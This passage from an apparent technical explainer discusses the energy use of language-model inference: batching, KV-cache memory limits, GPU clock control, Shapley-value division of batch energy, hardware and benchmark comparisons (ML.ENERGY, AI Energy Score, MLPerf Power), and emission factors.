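This can happen when requests arrive slightly faster than a server completes them. Suppose two requests arrive per second and the server completes 1.9. The queue grows by one request every ten seconds, so after ten minutes 60 requests are waiting and a new one waits about 32 seconds. After 20 minutes the wait is 63 seconds. A server that completes two requests per second would have almost no queue. The ratio between the two servers' response times therefore grows with the length of the test and greatly exaggerates the 5% difference in their speeds.

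Energy comparisons that use a latency limit also depend on the test load. A configuration will miss almost any limit if the load is just above its capacity, even if it uses less energy per token and would meet the limit with 5% less traffic. Anwar and Keshvadi recommend reporting latency together with the throughput that the server can sustain.

### Why larger batches save energy and cost time

All requests in a batch share the energy for reading the model's weights and the static power, which a chip draws whether or not its circuits are busy. Each request then adds its own arithmetic and KV cache reads. For a batch of *B* requests:

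energy per token = shared energy per step / *B* + added energy per request

inter-token latency = shared time per step + *B* × added time per request

The table below uses invented values of 5 J and 20 milliseconds for the shared part, and 0.08 J and 0.1 milliseconds for each request.

| Batch size | Energy per token | Inter-token latency | Tokens per second, all users | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
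| 1 | 5.08 J | 20.1 ms | 50 | 253 W |
| 8 | 0.71 J | 20.8 ms | 385 | 271 W |
| 32 | 0.24 J | 23.2 ms | 1,379 | 326 W |
| 64 | 0.16 J | 26.4 ms | 2,424 | 383 W |
| 256 | 0.10 J | 45.6 ms | 5,614 | 559 W |

Increasing the batch from one request to eight cuts energy per token by 86% and lengthens the wait for each token by only 3%. Increasing it from 64 to 256 cuts energy per token by 37%, but each user waits 73% longer. Energy per token can't fall below the 0.08 J that each request adds, however large the batch.

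A latency limit restricts the batch sizes in this table that a server can use. If users must receive a token every 30 milliseconds, the server can run 100 requests at once and uses 0.13 J per token. A limit of 25 milliseconds halves the batch to 50 requests and raises the energy to 0.18 J per token.

### How much batching saves in practice

Chung and colleagues measured this trade-off on H100 and B200 GPUs, across 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations. Three tasks involve only text (conversation, graduate-level science questions and code completion), and the other four involve images or video. For each language model, the team varied the batch size and the number of GPUs.

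Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, while latency, power and throughput all rose. The savings leveled off once the GPU was busy. Qwen 3 Coder 30B on one B200 approached that point at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit in memory.

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. When they ran models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, energy per token fell more than 20-fold as the batch size rose from 1 to 32. Such comparisons depend heavily on the starting batch size. In the invented table, going from 1 to 32 requests saves a factor of 21, while going from 8 to 64 saves a factor of 4.5. Ma and colleagues also ran vLLM in a mode that leaves the GPU idle between operations, which probably made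 their single-request figures unusually high.

### How memory ends the gain

A server can add requests to a batch only while it has room for their KV caches. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate the limit for Llama-3.1-8B on their L4, which has 24 GB of memory. The weights take about 16 GB, leaving at most 8 GB for the caches. Each token's keys and values take 128 KiB, so a 4,096-token prompt takes 512 MiB, and at most 15 such requests fit. If 90% of every prompt is the same text and the server stores that part only once, at most 139 fit.

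More memory can therefore save energy even when it requires another GPU. Chung and colleagues could run at most 64 requests at once of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one H100 with 80 GB. With two H100s, they could run 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200, with 180 GB, could already run 3,072 requests, so adding a second one increased the energy per token.

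Long answers fill the memory faster, which makes batches smaller, but this explains only a small part of the extra energy that reasoning uses. Qwen 3 32B's reasoning answers used 23 times as much energy as its conversational ones, 2,192 J against 95 J. They had 11.2 times as many tokens, and each token took more energy, by a factor of 1.5 because of longer caches and a further 1.4 because of the smaller batch. More memory could reduce the last factor by allowing larger batches, but it would not change the number of tokens.

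Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory for the amount of computation they do on each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters. Qwen 3 235B A22B uses only 22 billion parameters per token, but it used more energy per token than the 32B model because it needed several GPUs to hold all 235 billion.

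Sometimes another part of the server limits the batch before memory does. When users send images or video, the CPU has to convert them before the GPU can start. Chung and colleagues found that this conversion limited the batch for Qwen 3 VL 8B, a model that accepts both, while part of its KV cache memory was unused. A faster GPU would have been idle for even more of the time. Across three Qwen models, energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times as high with images as with text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as high with video.

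### Serving software under different workloads

Serving software also affects energy in ways other than batching. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain PyTorch program with vLLM on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, using records of real traffic. The records were short conversations from BurstGPT, and longer conversations and code completion from two sets collected on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

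The team grouped requests by prompt and answer length, measured the energy of a full batch for each group, and multiplied it by the number of batches needed. They did not replay the traffic as it arrived. They also calculated an ideal figure, which assumes that the GPU always performs arithmetic at its maximum rated speed and power.

| Workload | Mean prompt | Mean answer | PyTorch, above ideal | vLLM, above ideal | Saving with vLLM |
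|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT | 257 tokens | 35 tokens | 507% | 64% | 73% |
| Azure conversation | 1,632 tokens | 106 tokens | 490% | 64% | 72% |
| Azure code | 2,511 tokens | 23 tokens | 103% | 27% | 38% |

The code workload saved the least, probably because prefill makes up most of it. Prefill keeps the GPU busy even in a simple program, so better software has less waste to remove.

The savings of 72 to 73% are an upper estimate for a service that people use interactively. Fernandez and colleagues assumed that all requests were available in advance and nobody was waiting, so they could always fill the largest batch. They also measured the savings against a plain PyTorch baseline, which few operators would use for a commercial service. The workloads exclude answers of more than 512 tokens, so the results don't cover reasoning models.

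Several techniques saved energy only at certain batch sizes. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model reads its weights less often, but it also does arithmetic on proposals that it then rejects. This extra arithmetic adds little energy use when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Fernandez and colleagues found that speculative decoding saved up to 29% of the energy at small batch sizes but used 26% more than ordinary decoding at a batch size of 128.

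Continuous batching, which fills a place in the batch as soon as an answer finishes, also increased energy use slightly in small batches but reduced it by up to about 5% in large ones. The true benefit is probably larger, because the test requests came from a single dataset and had similar lengths, so few places became free early.

The conflict between speed and energy is clearest when a model is split over several GPUs. When handling one request at a time, running Llama-3.1-8B on two GPUs instead of one cut latency by 40% and raised energy by 29%. Four GPUs cut latency by 61% and raised energy by 55%. The model fits on one GPU, so the extra memory brought no benefit in this test.

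### Slowing the clock within a latency limit

An operator can also save energy by lowering the GPU's clock speed when answers arrive faster than users need them. Power rises with the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. Slowing the clock therefore reduces power by more than it reduces speed. At very low speeds, the energy rises again because the GPU draws static power for longer.

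In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) built a controller that searches for the lowest point on this curve while staying within latency limits. They ran it on a server with eight A100s, with separate GPUs for prefill and decode. The limits were 400 milliseconds to the first token for short and medium prompts, two seconds for long ones, and 100 milliseconds between tokens at the 95th percentile.

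For prefill, the controller predicts the time and energy needed to process the waiting prompts at each clock speed. Of the speeds that meet the deadline, it chooses the one that uses the least energy. For decode, it checks recent token delays every 20 milliseconds. It raises the clock by 15 MHz if the 95th percentile of those delays is above the limit, and lowers it by 15 MHz if the percentile is below 65% of the limit.

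The savings depended on how busy the server was. The following results are for Qwen3-14B and conversation traffic from Alibaba:

| Requests per second | GPU energy saved | First token within limit, default → GreenLLM | Gap between tokens within limit, default → GreenLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 99.3% → 98.9% | 98.2% → 99.6% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 99.5% → 99.2% | 98.6% → 95.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 96.0% → 98.2% | 98.6% → 96.0% |
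| 8 | 11.2% | 89.9% → 95.7% | 96.1% → 95.1% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 84.9% → 88.2% | 90.7% → 90.9% |

A busy server has little time to spare, so the controller has to keep the clock speed high. GreenLLM also gives long prompts a separate queue so they don't delay short ones. At high load, this made first tokens arrive on time more often, but it saved almost no energy on its own.

Savings with the same model were 29 to 34% on Azure traffic thinned out to suit a single server. The paper's summary puts the increase in missed limits below 3.5%, but some of its results are worse. In one run with Qwen3-30B, the share of requests that met the limit on time between tokens fell from 99.8% to 93.8%.

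Users wait longer even when the server meets its response-time limits. At light load, the 90th-percentile gap between tokens rose from 40–46 milliseconds to 60–66. Someone reading the answer would hardly notice, but a program that needs the complete answer would wait almost 50% longer.

Ma and colleagues also compared fixing the GPU's clock speed with capping its power. A power cap sets a maximum number of watts and leaves the clock speed to the driver. For answers of up to about 4,000 tokens, fixing a lower clock speed saved 20 to 32% of decode energy, in most cases with almost no loss of throughput. Power caps between 280 and 700 W had no useful effect on single requests, because the GPU drew only 150 to 215 W. With large batches and long answers, a 280 W cap did limit the GPU's power, and it cut throughput by up to 44%.

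For answers of 16,000 tokens or more in large batches, lowering the GPU's clock speed saved less than 10% of the energy in models with grouped-query attention. A slower clock therefore helps least on full servers, which already use the least energy per token. Part of the saving on lightly loaded GPUs may also be specific to the software. Ma and colleagues explain that the slower operations filled gaps in which the GPU would have been idle. A production server with fewer such gaps may save less energy.

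### Dividing a shared batch between two requests

The energy counter gives one total for the whole batch. That is enough to calculate the average energy per request. But a company that wants to charge a customer for electricity, or report the emissions of one application, needs to know each request's share of the total.

Batching can save energy, but a meter can't show how much of the saving belongs to each request. In an invented example, request A has a 6,000-token prompt and needs 200 decode steps, while request B has a 1,000-token prompt and needs 500. Reading a prompt takes 0.02 J per token, and a decode step takes 1.4 J for one request or 1.5 J for two batched together. Alone, A uses 120 + 280 = 400 J and B uses 20 + 700 = 720 J. Batched, they use 140 J for the prompts, 300 J for the 200 steps they share and 420 J for B's last 300 steps. The total is 860 J, which is 260 J less than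 running them separately.

The Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, assigns each request the energy it adds, averaged over the orders in which the requests could have joined. If A comes first, A adds 400 J and B adds 460 J. If B comes first, B adds 720 J and A adds 140 J. The averages are 270 J for A and 590 J for B.

Simpler rules give very different answers:

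| Rule for dividing 860 J | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output tokens | 692 J | 168 J |
| KV cache size × time held | 569 J | 291 J |
| Energy each would use alone | 307 J | 553 J |
| Output tokens only | 246 J | 614 J |
| Shapley value | 270 J | 590 J |

Counting all tokens equally assigns 81% of the energy to A because A has a long prompt. But in this example, an output token takes about 70 times as much energy as a prompt token when one request runs alone.

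### Measuring the reference division

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, used a system called JouleShare to measure Shapley values on real hardware. They ran all 255 groups that eight requests can form, from single requests to the full eight, on an A800, a version of the A100. They measured each group's GPU energy above idle and calculated each request's average contribution.

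One experiment measured the energy used by 80 sets of eight requests, running each set both together and one request at a time. It covered four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and four kinds of workload, and produced 40,800 measurements. When the eight requests started at the same moment, they used 1,989 J on average, against 8,532 J one at a time, a saving of 77%. When they started half a second apart, the saving was 69%.

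The team scored each rule by adding up the absolute differences between the energy it assigned to each request and that request's Shapley value, then dividing the sum by the batch's energy. Each joule assigned to the wrong request counts twice, because one request gets too much and another too little. Splitting the energy by prompt and output tokens scored 0.440 for simultaneous starts and 0.458 for staggered ones, so it assigned 22 to 23% of the energy to the wrong requests.

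That average depends heavily on the mixture of requests. The score was between 0.09 and 0.22 for ordinary chat, but it reached 0.93 for artificial groups that combined very short and very long prompts. The team deliberately included a wide range of prompt lengths in each group, so a service with similar requests would have smaller errors. Repeating part of the experiment on an A40 and an H100 gave similar scores.

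In the group with the largest error, one request had an 8,254-token prompt and a 377-token answer. The token rule assigned it 2,528 J of the group's 3,601 J, while its Shapley value was 975 J. Another request had a 39-token prompt and a 376-token answer. The rule assigned it 122 J, while its Shapley value was 533 J.

These two requests also give reason to doubt the reference itself. When each ran alone, the long-prompt request used only about 7% more energy than the short-prompt one, or roughly 150 J based on the averages for that model and workload. But processing 8,254 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes an A800 at least 0.8 seconds at its maximum arithmetic speed, which uses about 300 J at full power.

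Prefix caching would explain the missing energy. JouleShare sends each prompt many times in different groups, and Luo and colleagues do not report clearing or disabling the cache. Ma and colleagues found that with vLLM's default settings, measurements using repeated prompts understated prefill energy by more than a factor of ten. If caching had the same effect here, the Shapley values are too low for long prompts that the server has not processed before. Adding 300 J would raise the long request's share of the batch from 27% to about 33%, still less than half of the 70% that the token rule assigns it.

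The test is also weaker evidence about Chung and colleagues' method than it may seem, because JouleShare's token rule counts prompt and output tokens equally, while theirs counts only output tokens. On the same group of eight, their rule scores 0.19, against 0.86 for the rule that counts both. Their rule does about as well as dividing by the energy each request uses alone, which an operator can't measure on a live server. This result comes from a single group, and a service with long, new prompts and very short answers would also need to count the energy used in prefill.

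### Cheaper approximations

An operator can't run 255 extra experiments for every eight requests, so Luo and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each request's Shapley share from its prompt and output token counts relative to those of the other requests in the batch. The formula scored 0.116 for simultaneous starts and 0.177 for staggered ones, and takes about 0.003 milliseconds per request.

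Most of the improvement came from counting prompt and output tokens separately. When the team merged them into one total and tested the formula on a model not used to fit it, the score worsened from 0.127 to 0.395. The formula kept some of its accuracy on larger groups of 16 requests on an H100, scoring 0.197 and 0.283 against Shapley values estimated from a sample of joining orders. Nobody has yet tested it on live traffic, where batches are often much larger and requests come and go continuously.

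Operators could instead allocate energy by memory use, giving each request a share proportional to the size of its KV cache multiplied by the time the server holds it. This makes sense when a server is short of memory, because a large cache keeps other requests out of the batch and raises their energy per token. Token counts don't capture this effect, and neither does a Shapley value calculated only for the requests that fit.

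But memory use is a poor basis for dividing all of a batch's energy among its requests when caches are small compared with the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a cache of 8,254 tokens takes about 1.1 GB and the weights take 16 GB, so in a small batch the GPU mostly reads weights. In JouleShare's group of eight requests, multiplying cache size by the number of decode steps would assign the long request 73% of the energy, slightly more than the token rule does. A better rule would divide the energy of reading the weights equally among the requests in each step, divide only the energy of reading caches by cache size, and assign each request the energy of its own prefill.

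All these rules divide up a total, and a request's share of that total differs from the energy it adds. If B is already running in the two-request example, sending A raises the server's energy use by only 140 J, about half of A's Shapley value. The 140 J figure is useful for deciding whether sending A is worth its electricity, but not as a general way to assign energy to requests. Assigning each request only the energy it adds to the other would account for 140 + 460 = 600 J and leave 260 J of the batch's energy unassigned.

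Idle power needs a separate allocation rule. JouleShare subtracts it before dividing energy among requests, because the GPU would draw that power whichever requests were running. A provider that reports its full electricity use has to add idle power back and distribute it as well. The amount will be substantial if a server spends hours each night waiting for requests.

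## How can results from different hardware be compared?

The same language model can use twice as much energy on one set of GPUs as on another, and a stricter response-time limit can change which set uses less. Hardware normalisation means either holding something constant across machines, such as response time or total output, or multiplying a result from one machine by a factor to estimate the result on another. These methods measure different things, so two correct comparisons of the same GPUs can give different results.

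| Method | Question it answers | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| One reference machine for all models | Which model uses less energy on this machine? | Whether the order holds on other machines |
| Each machine's lowest-energy setting | How little energy can each machine use? | How long users wait at that setting |
| Equal latency limit | Which machine uses less energy if users may wait only so long? | How much the result depends on the limit chosen |
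| Equal throughput | How much power does each type of machine need for the same total output? | How quickly each user gets an answer |
| Rescaling by rated power | What might an unmeasured machine use? | Differences in speed and in actual power |
| Rescaling by a measured ratio | What might a model use on machine B, given its result on machine A? | How the ratio changes with the model and the load |

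### The H100 and B200 at equal latency

Chung and colleagues compared NVIDIA's H100 GPU with the newer B200 under limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds on median inter-token latency. For each type of GPU, they took the batch size and number of GPUs that used the least energy within the limit. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons. Its median saving was 35%, but individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the same model and task can appear under more than one limit.

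The 82% saving came from Qwen 3 235B A22B Thinking on graduate-level science questions, and memory probably explains much of it. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take 470 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves at most 170 GB for the KV caches of very long answers. Eight B200s would leave about 970 GB, enough for much larger batches.

The main exceptions occurred at the 50-millisecond limit. Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking used less energy on two H100s than on one B200. With the model split over two GPUs, each decode step was short enough for a batch of 128 requests to stay within the limit, while the single B200 could run only 64. The larger batch saved more energy than the communication between the two H100s used. An 8-bit version of Qwen 3 235B A22B Instruct gave a similar result, with a batch size of 192 on eight H100s and 64 on two B200s. At looser limits, the B200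 could also run large batches and again used less energy.

The size of the first exception is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that the H100s used 53% less energy than the B200, which would mean that the B200 used 113% more. But it also reports that the B200's worst result in any comparison was 53% more energy.

Counting only GPU energy probably favours the H100s in these cases, because eight H100s use a whole server's processors and fans, while two B200s use only part of a server's. The number of GPUs also affects the results within a generation. For the 8-bit Thinking version of the 235-billion-parameter model, the H100 results fell between those of two B200s and four B200s.

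A newer GPU generation does not always save energy. In 2025, *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that Llama 3.1 8B used similar amounts of energy on the A100 and the H100. Memory limits the speed of decode, so the H100's extra arithmetic capacity did little to shorten the work or raise the power draw.

### A stricter speed requirement

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks. In November 2026 it published the first results of MLPerf Endpoints, which tests systems on coding and office tasks with many turns. NVIDIA (2026) used these results to compare two of its rack-sized systems running the model Kimi K3. Each system had to deliver an average of at least 50 tokens per second to every user, or one token every 20 milliseconds. That is 2.5 times as fast as the strictest limit in Chung and colleagues' comparison.

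| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Stated power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Much of the newer system's 11-fold advantage depends on the speed requirement. The older GB300 system handled only one request per GPU at a time, so it gained the least from batching, while the newer Vera Rubin system handled 32. A looser requirement would have let the GB300 system batch more requests and would probably have narrowed the gap. The requirement also sets no separate limit on the time to first token, which was twice as long on the Vera Rubin system.

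Dividing power by throughput gives 2.4 J per token for Vera Rubin and 27 J for GB300, but these are not metered energy figures. NVIDIA says it compared provisioned power, the supply set aside for a system, although it calls the same numbers "operating power" in a footnote. The Vera Rubin results were also provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified them.

Another test of these two systems gave a much smaller ratio. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin achieved up to 3.7 times the other system's throughput in MLPerf Inference v6.1. Those results were available by September 2026. The figure does not account for power, so it cannot be converted into an energy saving.

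### The same models on four kinds of hardware

Yang and Armour ran 47 configurations on four platforms, all in saturated serving with the same benchmarks and software. The platforms were the RTX PRO 6000, a pair of older RTX A6000 cards, and two products that combine a processor with a GPU, the GH200 for servers and the GB10 for desktops. The table gives the other platforms' energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 as a range, because the ratio depends on the number format of the weights. The rated power in the table is the power limit at which they ran each platform.

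| Platform | Rated power | Rated power relative to RTX PRO 6000 | Measured GPU energy relative to RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 600 W | 1 | 1 |
| Two RTX A6000s | 600 W | 1 | 1.9–2.2 |
| GH200 | 900 W | 1.5 | 0.61–0.77 |
| GB10 | 140 W, whole chip | 0.23 | 0.53–0.62 |

Energy use differed by up to a factor of four between platforms, but the order of the models barely changed. Every other platform had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the RTX PRO 6000, where 1 means the order is identical. For 47 configurations, that corresponds to a typical shift of about two places. Benchmark scores differed by a median of only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the set of efficient configurations differed by at most one model.

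The correlation is high partly because energy use varies widely among the models. On the RTX PRO 6000, an average benchmark run used 49 Wh with Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 1,307 Wh with Granite-4.2-30B in reasoning mode. Granite used about 27 times as much energy, so another platform would have to change their relative energy use by more than that factor to reverse their order. Models that differ by only 10% could easily swap ranks with little effect on the correlation.

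The stable ranking also applies only to busy servers. When Yang and Armour served seven configurations one request at a time on eight H100s, energy per token rose by a factor of between 2.9 and 18.5, depending on the configuration and benchmark. Suppose one model uses 0.5 J per token on a full server and another uses 2 J. If the first rises 18.5-fold and the second 2.9-fold, they use 9.3 and 5.8 J, and the order reverses. They did not repeat this test on the other platforms, so nobody knows whether different platforms would give the same ranking under light load.

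The same applies to models that do not fit in a GPU's memory. Yang and Armour ran two such models on a GH200 by keeping 57% and 91% of their weights in the CPU's memory. Compared with the trend for models that did fit, these two used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token and achieved 4 to 22% of the throughput. The actual increase in energy is larger, because the GPU reading leaves out the energy used by the CPU's memory.

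The four platforms can also be compared at equal throughput. To match the output of one RTX PRO 6000, a buyer would need roughly $24,000 to $34,000 of hardware at second-hand prices, and would pay $500 to $1,700 a year for the GPUs' electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Those bills correspond to continuous power of about 285 to 970 W. The ratio between them is close to the energy ratio in the table, as expected at equal throughput. But several slow machines can together match a fast machine's total output while each user waits longer.

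### Rescaling results to another machine

Rescaling by rated power, which multiplies a measured result by the ratio of two machines' power limits, can give the wrong energy. The two A6000s used about twice as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000, mainly because they took longer, but rescaling would give equal energy because both setups have a 600 W limit. For the GH200, measured energy fell by 23 to 39%, while rescaling would give a 50% increase.

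Multiplying rated power by each machine's running time accounts for differences in speed, but it assumes that the GPU always draws its maximum power. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that this assumption overstated energy by as much as 4.1 times, with the largest error for CodeGemma 2B on an H100.

Estimating energy from rated power can also distort comparisons between models on the same machine, because the overestimate is larger for some models than for others. In Yang and Armour's single-request test, eight H100s with a combined power limit of 5,600 W drew 1,700 to 1,900 W for mixture-of-experts models and 3,200 W for a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. An estimate based on rated power would be about three times the actual figure for the mixture-of-experts models and 1.75 times the actual figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

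A measured ratio is more accurate when the new workload resembles the one that produced it. For busy servers running models that fit in memory, a ratio of 0.69 between the GH200 and the RTX PRO 6000 would be within about 13% of the measured values for every weight format. The ratio between the B200 and the H100 varies much more. Applying Chung and colleagues' median of 0.65 to every model, task and latency limit would overestimate the best B200 case by a factor of 3.6 and give less than half the true value for the worst.

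### Chips that combine a processor and GPU

Chips that combine a processor and a GPU, such as the GB10, are difficult to compare with graphics cards because the energy readings cover different equipment. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 for the same work according to its GPU reading, and 1.03 times as much according to its package reading. Neither comparison is fair. The GB10's GPU reading leaves out its memory, which a graphics card's reading includes. Its package reading includes its processor, while the RTX PRO 6000's reading leaves out the Intel processor and 128 GB of main memory in that card's computer.

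Yang and Armour found that 59% of the GB10's package energy went to the GPU, 10% to the processor cores and 31% to everything else, including memory. Subtracting only the processor cores' energy from the package figure gives a ratio of about 0.93. This is probably still too high, because some of the other circuits have no counterpart on a graphics card.

The choice matters less for the GH200, whose GPU reading already includes the GPU's memory. Counting the whole module raises its ratio to the RTX PRO 6000 from 0.64 to 0.73. The equipment outside the GPU reading draws a nearly constant 77 W on the GH200 and 34 W on the GB10, but the GB10's GPU draws only about 50 W, so including that equipment increases the GB10's total by a much larger proportion. Measuring each complete computer with a wall meter would remove the mismatch, but the results would also depend on each computer's processor,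 fans and power supply.

### Three benchmarks and their rules

The three main energy benchmarks handle hardware differences in their own ways. AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, uses one reference GPU. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark looks for the lowest-energy setting on each GPU, and MLPerf Power measures complete machines that companies submit.

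| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY Benchmark | MLPerf Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | H100 with 80 GB | H100 and B200 | The submitter's own system |
| Load | One request at a time | Full batch, steady state | The load of the MLPerf performance test |
| Equipment counted | GPU | GPU | Whole system, at the wall |
| Instrument | GPU sensor | GPU sensor | External power analyser |
| Main result | Wh per 1,000 requests, and one to five stars | Joules per response | Performance together with power |

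For text generation, AI Energy Score gives each model 1,000 prompts with a mean length of about 370 tokens, and averages the GPU energy over ten runs. It uses 16-bit weights unless an open model's settings specify a compressed format. Companies can test private models in a software container that checks for an H100 GPU, then submit the logs. Results from other hardware do not count towards the public ranking.

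The project divides text models into three size classes and rates each class separately, so a large model with five stars may use more energy than a small model with one star. Models in the middle class must run on a single H100 and can have up to 66 billion parameters. But at 16 bits, the weights of a 50-billion-parameter model take up 100 GB, which is more than one H100 can hold, so a model of that size can run on one only in a compressed format.

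The published rules also give two incompatible methods for assigning stars. One divides the energy range into five equal intervals, and the other divides the models into five equal groups. If five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 Wh, the first method gives five stars to each of the first four models and one star to the 100 Wh model, while the second gives each model a different rating. Under either method, the project recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars without using more energy.

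The ML.ENERGY Benchmark reached version 3.0 in February 2026. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) lists new reasoning tasks, newer models and the B200 among the additions. The benchmark multiplies average energy per token at full batch by the average length of a response, so a model that writes long answers scores worse. Users can set a latency limit and look up the setting that uses the least energy within it. In the benchmark's 2025 results for Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-energy setting within a limit of 100 milliseconds per token took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy than the fastest setting.

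MLPerf Power has the widest measurement boundary because its rules require submitters to measure the whole system "at the wall" with prescribed software. According to MLCommons' *Power Measurement*, the machine draws its electricity through a certified analyser, which a second computer controls. A first run finds the right current and voltage ranges for the analyser, and a second run keeps them fixed because automatic switching could spoil the readings.

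According to *MLPerf Power* (2024), by Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 20 organisations developed the method, and its techniques are adapted to systems of very different sizes. Power results are optional, and few companies provide them. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), the September 2025 round included only two, one for a data-centre system from Lenovo and one for a smaller system from GATEOverflow. One suitable power analyser costs about $3,000, and cloud customers usually can't connect one to the hardware they rent.

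### Which rankings could differ

Results from AI Energy Score and the ML.ENERGY Benchmark are most likely to conflict for models that benefit unusually strongly from batching. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, so it should use more energy when each model handles one request. But Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, which limits its batch size. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that, on an A100, Small could use less energy than Mini once the batches were big enough.

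The energy ranking of a model's 8-bit and 16-bit versions could also reverse as batch size changes. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons. Yang and Armour also found that 8-bit weights used less energy on saturated servers, in 27 of 28 pairs, and saved 27% on average. Neither team compared the two formats at a batch size of one, which AI Energy Score uses, so the ranking under its rules is less certain.

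The benchmarks can also differ widely on how much energy reasoning adds. AI Energy Score's December 2025 study found a 30-fold average increase for reasoning models, according to Fortune (2025). The increase in Yang and Armour's pairs was 3.7-fold. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models and prompts. The 30-fold figure comes from comparing reasoning models both with models that cannot reason and with models that have reasoning switched off, while Yang and Armour used the same weights on both sides of each comparison.

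MLPerf Power could rank machines differently from the other two because it measures the energy used by the whole system. Suppose, hypothetically, that one server uses 0.30 J per token in its GPUs and 0.25 J elsewhere, while another uses 0.35 J and 0.10 J. The second server uses more GPU energy but less energy in total, 0.45 J per token compared with 0.55 J. MLPerf Power is less useful for choosing a language model, because it tests at most a few models for each task.

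## How does energy become an emission estimate, and which factor should be used?

An emission estimate is the energy used multiplied by an emission factor, but the factors available for the same electricity can differ severalfold because they measure different things. Energy alone is enough to rank language models. For the emissions of a particular service, the best starting point is the average factor for the grid that supplies its servers, with any credit for clean-energy contracts shown separately. Someone deciding when or where to run a large job needs to estimate how power stations would respond to the extra demand.

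### One prompt under seven factors

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used power readings from Google's own servers to estimate the energy of a text prompt to its Gemini assistant. The median in May 2025 was 0.24 Wh. That figure already includes cooling and other data-centre overhead, so only the emission factor is missing. At 380 g/kWh, for example:

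0.24 Wh ÷ 1,000 × 380 g/kWh = 0.091 g

| Emission factor | g/kWh | Electricity emissions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024, after clean-energy contracts | 94 | 0.023 g |
| California grid, 2022 average | 198 | 0.048 g |
| Google, 2024, before clean-energy contracts | 345 | 0.083 g |
| Illustrative grid average | 380 | 0.091 g |
| World average, 2025 | 435 | 0.104 g |
| CodeCarbon's fallback value | 475 | 0.114 g |
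| Gas generation at the data centre | 640 | 0.154 g |

Google reported 0.03 g for this prompt. About 0.023 g of that comes from electricity, and about 0.010 g from making the hardware and from Google's direct emissions. The electricity estimate at 640 g/kWh is almost seven times Google's electricity figure for the same energy.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, uses a default emission factor of 640 g/kWh. This factor applies to a data centre that generates its own electricity from gas. Some data centres do this, but the factor is a poor choice for a service that runs on grid electricity.

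### What each factor describes

An invented grid shows how the factors relate. In one year it generates 10 billion kWh, 6 billion from wind and solar and 4 billion from gas plants that emit 450 g/kWh. Companies have contracts for half of the wind and solar electricity.

| Factor | Question it answers | Value on this grid |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based average | What is the average for all electricity on the grid? | 180 g/kWh |
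| Market-based, with a contract | What do the plants under contract to the buyer emit? | 0 g/kWh |
| Market-based, without a contract | What is the average for the electricity that nobody has claimed? | 257 g/kWh |
| Short-run marginal | How much do emissions rise if someone uses one more kilowatt-hour now? | 450 g/kWh when a gas plant responds |
| Hourly average | What is the grid's average in the hour of use? | For example, 90 g/kWh at noon and 270 in the evening |
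| Life-cycle average | What is the average if it includes supplying fuel and building plants? | 224 g/kWh, if this adds 80 g for gas and 20 g for wind and solar |

These choices can be combined. A factor may be location-based, hourly and life-cycle at once, so "grid average" is an incomplete description.

### Location-based and market-based factors

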